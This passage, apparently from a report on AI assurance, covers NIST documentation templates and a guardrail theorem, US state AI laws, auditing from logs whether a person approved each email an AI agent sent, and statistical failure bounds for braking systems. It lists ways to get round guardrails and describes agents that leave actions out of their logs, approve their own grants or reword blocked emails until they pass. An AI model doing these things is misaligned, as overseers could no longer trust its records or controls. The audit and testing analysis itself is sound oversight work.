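| Confidence interval | Evaluation reliability metrics and results | Optional |
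| Performance under attack or on changed data | Robustness metrics and results | Optional |
| Who tested from outside, and with what access | Third-party evaluation | Optional |
| Weaknesses that testing revealed | Performance limitations | Recommended if users might not notice them |
| Checks for drift after release | Monitoring mechanisms | Recommended |
| Certifications | Framework adherence or compliance | Optional |

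A company can fill in only the first row and still conform to the draft standard, so a conforming document is not evidence that anyone tested the model. A certification scheme based on the eventual standard could be stricter, because the draft allows such schemes to make recommended fields mandatory.

The templates cover only datasets and models, and Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters. This excludes any software around the model, including classifiers that screen its output. Suppose the loan company adds a rule in code that sends every application within ten points of the cut-off to a loan officer. The rule might prevent more wrong rejections than a year of retraining, and an outsider could test it in an afternoon. But the template has no field for it, and the company cannot put the rule in the evaluation field because each field may contain only information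 that matches its description.

Under the draft, it can add its own field. An industry group could also write a profile for lenders that includes one. Without such a profile, each vendor would describe its safeguards in a different place and in different terms, which would defeat much of the template's purpose.

NIST says it made this exclusion because documentation of whole systems is less mature and because it found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, objected in its comments on an earlier draft. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the group argued that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact, and that it pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems. The group wanted NIST at least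 to name system documentation as future work, which the July draft does.

The group has the better argument about AI agents, because what an agent can do depends heavily on the tools and permissions around the model. The gap also limits the draft's use in Europe, because the AI Act's technical file describes a high-risk system. A completed AI 300-1 template could supply some of the file's contents but could not replace it.

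### What the June 2026 theorem proves

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, which it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of taking a "one and done" approach to security. NIST says the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (an input written to get around them), but the theorem in the paper is much narrower.

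*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, sets out the proof. The paper appeared as a preprint (Vassilev, 2025) and then in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* (Vassilev, 2026). Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

The preprint starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy Π blocks some of these prompts. The set of blocked prompts, Γ, is infinite, since anyone can put a harmless sentence in front of a blocked prompt and get a longer one that the policy should also block. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p proves T. The main theorem is then:

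For every checker C there is a true statement T about Γ such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

In the proof, T is the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. The argument has four steps:

1. Only finitely many algorithms have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Vassilev constructs a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
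3. This program is short. It contains the number n once, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If n is 1,000,000 and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
4. If the program ever stopped, it would be an algorithm of far fewer than a million bits that outputs x, just after the checker had accepted a proof that no such algorithm exists. So the program never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of T for any x.

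The unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would catch it. Vassilev concludes in a sentence of prose that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the theorem. For example, if a policy blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb", the blocked set is infinite and the theorem applies, yet a one-line program enforces the policy without error. The proof also presupposes some procedure for telling which prompts are blocked, because its search program has to go through them one by one.

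A further theorem covers real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. For these systems, a complete list of blocked prompts would, in principle, make a perfect filter, but nobody could compile it, because with 100 possible characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 50 characters. This obstacle is the amount of testing required, not a limit on what can be proved. The argument for the theorem also has two cases, and in one of them the chosen statement is false, so it cannot be an example of an unprovable truth.

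A result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) fits the practical problem better. For a model that can produce any finite string, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Both requirements matter, because a guard that blocked every output would meet the first. A rule that no loan offer may exceed €20,000 meets the condition. A rule against misleading financial advice probably doesn't, at least in the legal sense of "misleading". The result gives no estimate of how often guards fail in practice.

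Together these arguments count against a certificate that promises resistance to every possible attack on a policy about meaning. They do not count against the loan company's bound, which concerns the rate of errors on ordinary applications within a stated scope and so already allows for failures. They also do not count against a report that a system withstood 500 listed attacks, provided nobody reads it as covering attacks that are not on the list.

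The practical case for continuous monitoring is stronger than the mathematical one, because attackers adapt. Vassilev lists several ways to get around a guardrail, which include role-play, poetic language, gradual escalation over a conversation and confusing text in retrieved documents. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. A certificate based on last year's attacks may be accurate but offer little protection this month. NIST therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails as testers find them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

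Common names for attacks help a tester state more exactly which ones a certificate covers. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents that supplies such names, although the agency now writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier editions had "AI". Comments are open until 18 December.

### A framework under revision, and its official crosswalks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) was still the current version in August 2026, and its online edition carried a notice that a revision was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions concern subjects, not testing methods. A lender that measures wrong rejections by age can still file the result under Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, unless the revision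 goes further than the White House's instructions.

NIST also publishes official crosswalks between the framework and other documents. In 2023 it worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to complete one for AI Verify, that country's testing framework, which combines technical tests with checks on a company's processes. Another covers ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act.

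NIST describes these crosswalks as mappings of concepts and terms. They save work by showing a company with an AI Verify report which of NIST's outcomes the report is relevant to, but they do not make the two documents equivalent. A robustness test under AI Verify may cover the same subject as Measure 2.6, but Measure 2.6 depends on the organisation's own risk tolerance, which no outside test can supply. The same caution applies to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

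### When following the framework counts in court

A legislature can give a voluntary framework legal force, without making it compulsory, by offering a defence to firms that follow it. A buyer can also give the framework legal force by writing it into a contract.

In Texas, following NIST guidance can be part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The state's attorney general enforces it, and individuals cannot sue under it. A firm avoids liability if it discovers the violation itself in one of several ways, including through testing such as red teaming. An internal review also qualifies if the firm "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile,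 a 2024 companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Under the act's wording, following NIST protects a firm only if the firm also found the violation through its review. A firm that found the violation through testing does not need to have followed NIST. Commentators often call this provision a safe harbour for firms that follow NIST, which overstates the protection.

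Colorado's AI Act of 2024 relied on NIST more heavily. It required firms that deploy high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, assessed against NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It also gave a firm a defence if it could prove that it had discovered and cured the violation and otherwise complied with either one. Before these duties took effect, the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decisions that begins on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the risk management requirement and concentrates on notices, explanations and review for the people affected.

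Federal policy adds some uncertainty. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so overriding the Texas defence would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Suppose the Texas attorney general investigates the loan company over the gap between younger and older applicants. Age can be a protected characteristic, but under the act a difference in outcomes does not by itself prove intent to discriminate, so the company may not need a defence. If it does need one and relies on an internal review, it must show that the review found the problem and that the company substantially complied with a suitable framework. The Generative AI Profile is a poor fit for a model that only scores applications, so the company would probably rely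 on the main framework as the recognised alternative.

The act does not define substantial compliance, and NIST says its framework is not a checklist. The company would need to show which outcomes it chose and why, what risk tolerance it set, who was responsible, and what it did with the results. Its certificate that at most 2% of acceptable applicants are wrongly rejected would support a few outcomes under Measure. The certificate would not support the parts of the framework that cover responsibility and decisions, and as an average it hides the gap under investigation.

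The raw results are more useful to the company than a certificate. Broken down by age, they show that the model wrongly rejected 20% of acceptable applicants under 25. If the company noticed this itself, it can argue that it discovered the problem through testing. A certificate stating that nothing was wrong cannot support that defence, because the defence requires the company to have discovered a violation.

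Technical evidence can also help before a case reaches court. The attorney general may demand the metrics a firm uses, the known limitations of its system and a description of its post-release monitoring. After a notice of violation, the firm has 60 days to fix the problem and supply documents showing how it did so. One obvious document for the loan company to send would be a report of a new test on fresh files, with a separate error bound for applicants under 25.

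## Checking from an agent's logs that a person approved each email

Anyone can check the loan company's error rate by running the test again, but a claim about what a system did last March depends on the records it left. Zhao and colleagues work through such a claim in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In their teaching example, a firm uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to summarise the documents in a case folder and email documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The firm and its records are invented and no agent ran, so the example shows how to reason from logs but provides no measurements.

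### Rewriting the claim

The firm's sentence does not specify a period or define approval. An auditor could spend a week on the logs and still have to argue about whether a click in a chat window counts. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who or what writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four. The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, which requires practitioners to check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept an engagement.

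| Element | Entry for the email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names its recipient and attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email leaves |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorization server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway that every external email must pass |
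| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

A grant is a permission that the authorization server, a program separate from the agent, issues and records. The grant identifies the attachment by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a word in the file changes the hash, so approval of one draft of a contract does not cover the next.

The new claim is narrower than the firm's sentence. It covers only emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of a message without affecting the verdict. It also allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. A firm that received a favourable verdict on the narrow claim but kept advertising the broad one would mislead its customers.

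The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took at least one action within the scope that broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the records show that they captured every action within the scope, and each one conforms.
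- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor must then name the missing record.

The claim covers every email, so one unapproved email among thousands makes it false. A firm that can tolerate occasional lapses should instead claim a maximum rate of unapproved emails, and do so before the auditor opens the logs. Estimating that rate from a sample requires statistical methods that this approach does not include.

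### Five states of the evidence

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The configuration also lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, so the firm may want to tighten that permission. But the auditor cannot determine whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no record of the emails sent.

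In state B, three logs match for an email labelled tx-19. At 10:02:11 the authorization server logged a user's approval of a grant for one recipient and one attachment hash. That grant appears in the agent's log. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient, with a matching attachment hash that the gateway computed itself. This email met the policy, but establishing the March claim requires the same match for every other delivery.

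State C concerns tx-23, an email that the gateway logged as delivered to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log records that someone using the same account clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but it names no grant. The server's log is complete for the period when the server could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email, so the records contradict the March claim.

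The agent's own software wrote the confirmation of tx-23, so that record is the auditor's only evidence that anyone clicked. According to a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict covers only the policy, and does not show that the user wanted to stop the email or who is legally responsible for it.

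In state D, the agent's log contains no grant for email tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log might have contained one, so the evidence doesn't justify reporting a violation. The auditor classes the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

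In state E, the agent's log has a valid cryptographic seal but records three external emails with attachments, while the gateway records four from the agent's account. The server holds no grant matching the fourth email. The agent may have sent that email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email is undecidable until another record, such as one that identifies the sending program, shows who sent it.

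### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove why the verdicts come out this way, under a model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take.
- Independent writers, here the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
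- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record holds every event of its kind in the period.

The third assumption could fail if the agent can operate the user's browser, because it might approve its own grant while the user is signed in. Whether the second is acceptable depends on who is checking the logs. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server, which may satisfy the firm's management. A customer who distrusts the whole firm would want at least one record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

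A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Two different histories of March could produce the same log. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, each under a valid grant. In the other, it also sends c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of the log. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

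A gateway record that identifies the sender distinguishes the two histories, because only one of them contains email c. The record alone shows only that c left the firm. Together with a complete grant log that has no grant for c, it refutes the claim that a person approved each email.

A single email sent without approval refutes the claim that a person approved each one. Suppose the records show that the agent sent tx-23, and the complete grant log has no grant that covers it. Any grant for that email would have appeared in the log, so the claim is false in every history that fits the records, even if 10,000 other emails were properly approved.

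In the example, however, the refutation depends on the agent having logged tx-23 accurately. The gateway records only the account, so the agent's own entry is the only evidence that the agent sent the email. Without that entry, tx-23 would have looked like the fourth email in state E, and the less complete log would have given the firm a better verdict, "undecidable". The filled-in worksheet therefore recommends that the gateway record which program sends each email.

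The independent record must also show what the person approved. If a grant contained only "send an email", the user could have approved a message to the outside lawyer and the agent could have written to a newspaper instead, so no sound rule could infer from the record that the user approved the email that was sent. The IETF draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but omit details such as the recipient. A verification standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, comes closer. As quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), it calls for logs of security-critical actions that an agent takes on its own initiative to include "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes".

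### Intact logs and complete logs

Vendors often offer signed, hash-chained logs as audit trails. In a hash chain, the software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces. If someone later edits entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. A digital signature, made with a private key and checked with a public one, shows that the holder of the private key signed those entries.

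If the operator holds the key, it can rewrite the whole log, compute a new chain and sign it again. To expose this, someone outside the firm must hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of an earlier fingerprint. In the email case, no outsider holds one.

Chaining and signing log entries protects their integrity, meaning that nobody has changed them since the software wrote them. But these methods don't ensure completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. If the agent sends emails A, B and C but logs only A and B, the chain from A to B is still valid and the signature still verifies. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the agent numbers only what it writes. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's books, and they test completeness by tracing records from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the accounts.

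A log written by the audited party can never support the claim that a person approved each email, even if the log is signed. When the claim is true, the same signed log also fits a second history, in which one more email broke the policy and went unrecorded. The claim is false in that history, and the rule cannot tell the two histories apart, so it can never safely return "supported". An outside checkpoint does not change this, because it covers only the entries that the audited party submitted.

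In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software omit or invent log content in 28 runs. The software's own hash-chained log flagged none of the faults, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The paper also found omissions without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, with no sign in those records that anything was missing.

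A signature doesn't make an entry true either, because whoever holds a valid key can sign a well-formed false report, as Abak (2026) points out in *AIREP*, a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions. Abak's format also keeps separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows, the action taken and its observed effect. Neither the approval of an email nor its delivery proves that the other happened.

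A crash can also cause a log entry to be lost if the software sends the email first and writes its log in the background. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports that waiting until each record was safely stored raised the median delay per decision from about 0.14 to 16 milliseconds on one test machine. That may matter for a service that answers thousands of requests a second, but nobody will notice it when sending an email.

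To support the March claim, the auditor would need a gateway that no external email can bypass, and would have to match every delivery from the agent to a valid grant. Comparing the gateway's log with the agent's would also reveal emails missing from either one. The proofs show that certain evidence is necessary to support a claim, but not that any particular set of records is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real system. They suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting some records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

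The same approach works for other common claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records identify the versions of the model, its tools and its approval gate, and these match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers those controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
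| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to complete records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers, and whether anyone could tamper with the log |

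### What the AI Act requires of logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log must be able to capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and to helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

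The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act requires a record of who checked the output only for these systems.

Whether an agent that sends emails is high-risk depends on what it is used for. The firm's document agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications and emails the rejections probably would be, and these duties would apply to it from December 2027. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 does not specify who must write the log or require protection against tampering. A provider could arguably satisfy its wording with a log that the agent writes and the operator can edit, although the draft logging standards may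 add detail.

Article 19, reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Under the six-month minimum, either could lawfully delete a log entry from 6 March in early September, before a complaint arrives in October.

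Both articles cover logs that the high-risk system itself generates automatically. On a plain reading, they don't cover the grant log and the delivery log if the authorization server and the mail gateway are separate systems. The firm would then have to keep the agent's log, which can never support the claim on its own, but could delete the two logs that might support it. Losing the server's log in state D might not breach either article.

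### What an approval shows about oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

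A grant for tx-19 shows that a signed-in user approved a particular file for a particular recipient, but not that the user opened the file, noticed a client's name on page 12 or knew that the agent sometimes attaches the wrong version. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable awareness of automation bias and that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing it between providers and deployers. An approval log cannot show whether a provider's warnings worked on the user who gave the approval.

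Approval records are better evidence of poor oversight than of effective oversight. If the server's log showed one user approving 120 separate grants in four minutes, that user would be unlikely to have read the attachments. A slower pace would prove little, since the user might have been doing something else between approvals. The firm could learn more by occasionally preparing a test email with the wrong recipient and checking whether the approver refuses it.

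The log should also show what came before an approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email. The agent changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

### The same evidence under NIST's framework

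Under NIST's Measure function, the March records could show how the approval step worked in actual use. They would be better evidence for Measure 2.3, which covers performance in conditions similar to deployment, than a demonstration for a buyer. The independent assessor called for in Measure 1.3 would also need a record kept independently of the agent, because an outsider who reads only the agent's log cannot tell whether a person approved each email, any more than the firm's own staff can.

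The firm uses the verdicts in the Manage function. It should treat tx-23 as an incident, contact the recipient and find out why the email was sent without a grant. It should document tx-31 and the fourth email as events it cannot explain, then decide, based on its risk tolerance, whether to keep the agent running. The firm could also have the gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers an email, which would have stopped tx-23.

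### Objections

A signed, tamper-evident log is not enough on its own, though a vendor may argue that it is. It helps in a dispute about whether someone edited an entry after a complaint, if an outsider holds a checkpoint, but a customer cannot use it to check whether every email was logged.

A firm may reasonably be expected to log more than Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not meet even that article when people and AI work together, because they miss how people delegate tasks and exercise oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads the article more narrowly. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and it uses Article 14 to argue that records must be able to show whether oversight was possible. The narrower reading fits the text better, since remote biometric identification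 is the only use for which Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verify results.

On either reading, compliance with Article 12 would not show that a person approved each email, because the article does not specify which records are needed or who must write them. Automated compliance checks can have the same gap. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that looks for five logging faults: missing event types, missing fields, too short a retention period, manual or partial logging, and no link to the system's version. None of these faults concerns who wrote the log or whether anyone altered it.

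Some people would also require a person to confirm each email separately instead of approving batches. Zhao and colleagues reply that constant requests may encourage automation bias, and that approval of a defined batch can still be checked. Their reply is reasonable for ten routine documents going to one lawyer, but weaker for a batch of 200, where the approver may look at only the first few.

The objection about privacy and money is harder to dismiss. A delivery log shows whom a law firm emails and when, which can be sensitive even without the text. Approval records also let an employer monitor the staff who approve the emails. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues more generally that record-keeping can itself cause harm that organisations may need to reduce.

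Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For P-7, those fields would include the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, but not the body of the email. Replacing the recipient's address with a hash would add little protection. Beshane warns that hashes do not hide data that is easy to guess. Anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

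The added storage and delay look modest. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the outside log had to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although their own version stored 2.78 times as much. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks actions before they happen and keeps tamper-evident records. These figures leave out the staff time needed to compare logs and investigate mismatches, which could easily cost more than the storage. The firm in the example already has a mail gateway and an authorization server, so it would pay mostly for staff time. A firm whose agent acts through dozens of outside services might have to build a second record for each type of action, and could reasonably start with the actions that are hardest to undo.

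## A statistical failure bound for an automatic braking system

A carmaker that says its emergency brake will almost never overlook a pedestrian is making a prediction, whereas the verdicts on the firm's emails concerned past events. That prediction needs statistical support. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a method for turning such a prediction into a certificate (a statement produced by a technical method, not a legal document). They argue that the AI Act and NIST's framework both rely on the idea of acceptable risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable or how to check it.

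The method has two stages. In Stage One, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and, with the developer's help, defines an operating domain. The domain is the range of input variation the system must handle, such as glare or a scratched lens. In Stage Two, a tester runs the system on many varied inputs and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

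Stage Two treats the system as a black box, so the tester can run it without the model's internal parameters. It still requires the confidence score that the model gives each possible answer, which a finished product may not reveal. The computation comes from two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

### RoMA: failures around one image

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often small random changes to one input would cause a classifier to make a confident mistake. For a photograph of a pedestrian, the steps are:

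1. Make a set number of altered copies, say 1,000, each with a random change below a maximum size.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer. If it gives 70% to "pedestrian", 20% to "road sign" and 10% to "empty road", record 20%.
3. Check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using the Anderson–Darling test.
4. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is 0. Software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve. Repeat the test, and stop without a result if it fails again.
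5. Fit a normal curve and compute how much of it lies above a chosen confidence threshold. This share is the estimated failure probability.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 altered copies of an image. The recorded scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 lies (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the image gets a robustness score of about 96%.

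In this example, wrong answers with a confidence below 60% don't count as failures, because a system that unsure should warn its operator. This reasoning doesn't fit emergency braking well, since the driver may have no time to react to a warning.

With a failure rate of 4%, the tester could simply have counted the failures among the 10,000 copies. The normal curve becomes useful when failures are too rare to appear in the sample, but then nobody can check whether the curve fits near the failure threshold. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the threshold must be about six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically only a little over three above it.

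Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 has a streak of glare at the angle that makes the network miss the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 copies has about a 90% chance of containing none (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The scores in such a sample could look normal, and the curve fitted to them could give a failure probability of one in a billion when the true figure is one in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

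The scores are often not normally distributed before the transformation. When Levy and Katz tested RoMA on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced normal scores without it. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 82% of the runs in one experiment and 90% in another. Levy and Katz suggest that a tester who gets no result could take a larger sample or try other images. Replacing images is harmless in research, but in a certification test it would exclude images because of how the model behaves on them.

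Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the operating domain until the scores become normal, and marking the rest as uncertified. They also allow testing every possible variation, which is practical only when there are few. Narrowing the domain is honest if the certificate states the gap, but it partly undoes Stage One. If an authority had asked for a brake that handles both glare and scratches, it would have to decide whether to accept one certified only for glare.

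### gRoMA: from single images to a bound

A result for one photograph is of little use to a regulator. gRoMA therefore samples many images from one category, discards those the model already gets wrong, runs RoMA on each of the others and averages the scores. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For n independent values between 0 and 1:

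P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 1,000 images, this gives t = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Even if the model made no errors on the 1,000 images, the tester could use this bound to rule out only failure rates above 4.3%.

A regulator cares only about the risk that the true failure rate is higher than the estimate. A one-sided bound covers just that risk and replaces ln 40 with ln 20, so a margin of 0.001 needs ln 20 / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.5 million images.

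Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. A tester can get a much tighter bound if each trial either passes or fails and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

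| Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Images needed with Hoeffding, if the average failure rate is zero | Independent trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

The trials have to be independent in both columns. Three million altered copies of 3,000 photographs show only 3,000 different street scenes, so they are much weaker evidence about other streets than three million separate scenes would be.

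Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested their tool, gRoMA, on a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per category. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They reported that the probability of a score being off by more than five percentage points was below 0.16% in every category.

For 100 values between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 2·exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.2, which provides no assurance because a probability can't exceed 1. The much lower figure comes from assuming that every score lies within five standard deviations, calculated from the scores themselves. The inequality requires limits that no value can cross, and an image on which the model nearly always fails could cross these. The five-point margin is also more than ten times the gap between the best and worst categories,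 so it cannot support a ranking of them.

The bound accounts only for random variation in which images the tester drew, not for errors in each image's RoMA score. A badly fitting normal curve therefore distorts the average score without widening the margin.

gRoMA also discards the images that the model already gets wrong, so its failure rate excludes those errors. The network in the gRoMA experiment was 93.7% accurate, so it misclassified about 6% of the unaltered test images. Suppose a braking network misses 30 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear photographs, and 0.1% of the altered copies of the other 970. The gRoMA failure rate would be 0.1%, but the rate for all pedestrians would be about 3.1% if the network also misses the altered copies of the first 30. A certificate of this kind should include the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

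### The braking case

Levy and Perl apply the method to an automatic emergency braking system, whose neural network has to recognise pedestrians. They take their limit from aviation: a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per operating hour. They then divide it into a "risk budget" for three sensor problems: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise as the sensor ages. The budget is

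Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

where ωᵢ is how often condition i occurs. The developer samples photographs in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, simulates each condition, and uses RoMA and gRoMA to bound the failure rate. If the brake fails the test, the developer can see which condition caused the trouble and retrain the network for it.

The case contains no measurements and does not specify a data set, network, number of images or failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a "structured proof-of-concept" and say that full validation would require a real deployed system. Yet they conclude that the procedure, applied to a braking system, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate". The paper only describes what such a certificate would contain, and no braking system has received one.

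The sample size is a bigger obstacle than the missing data. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the number of samples in advance, for example for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. That limit requires ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Counting failures directly would still require 4.6 billion independent trials with no failures.

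The limit is also per hour, while RoMA and gRoMA estimate a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if each missed image were a separate failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴. The real limit could be much looser, because the network may well miss a pedestrian in one image and detect them in the next. But the same glare can spoil 50 images in a row. Comparing the estimate with the limit requires a model of how missed images add up to a failure to brake, and the paper has no such model.

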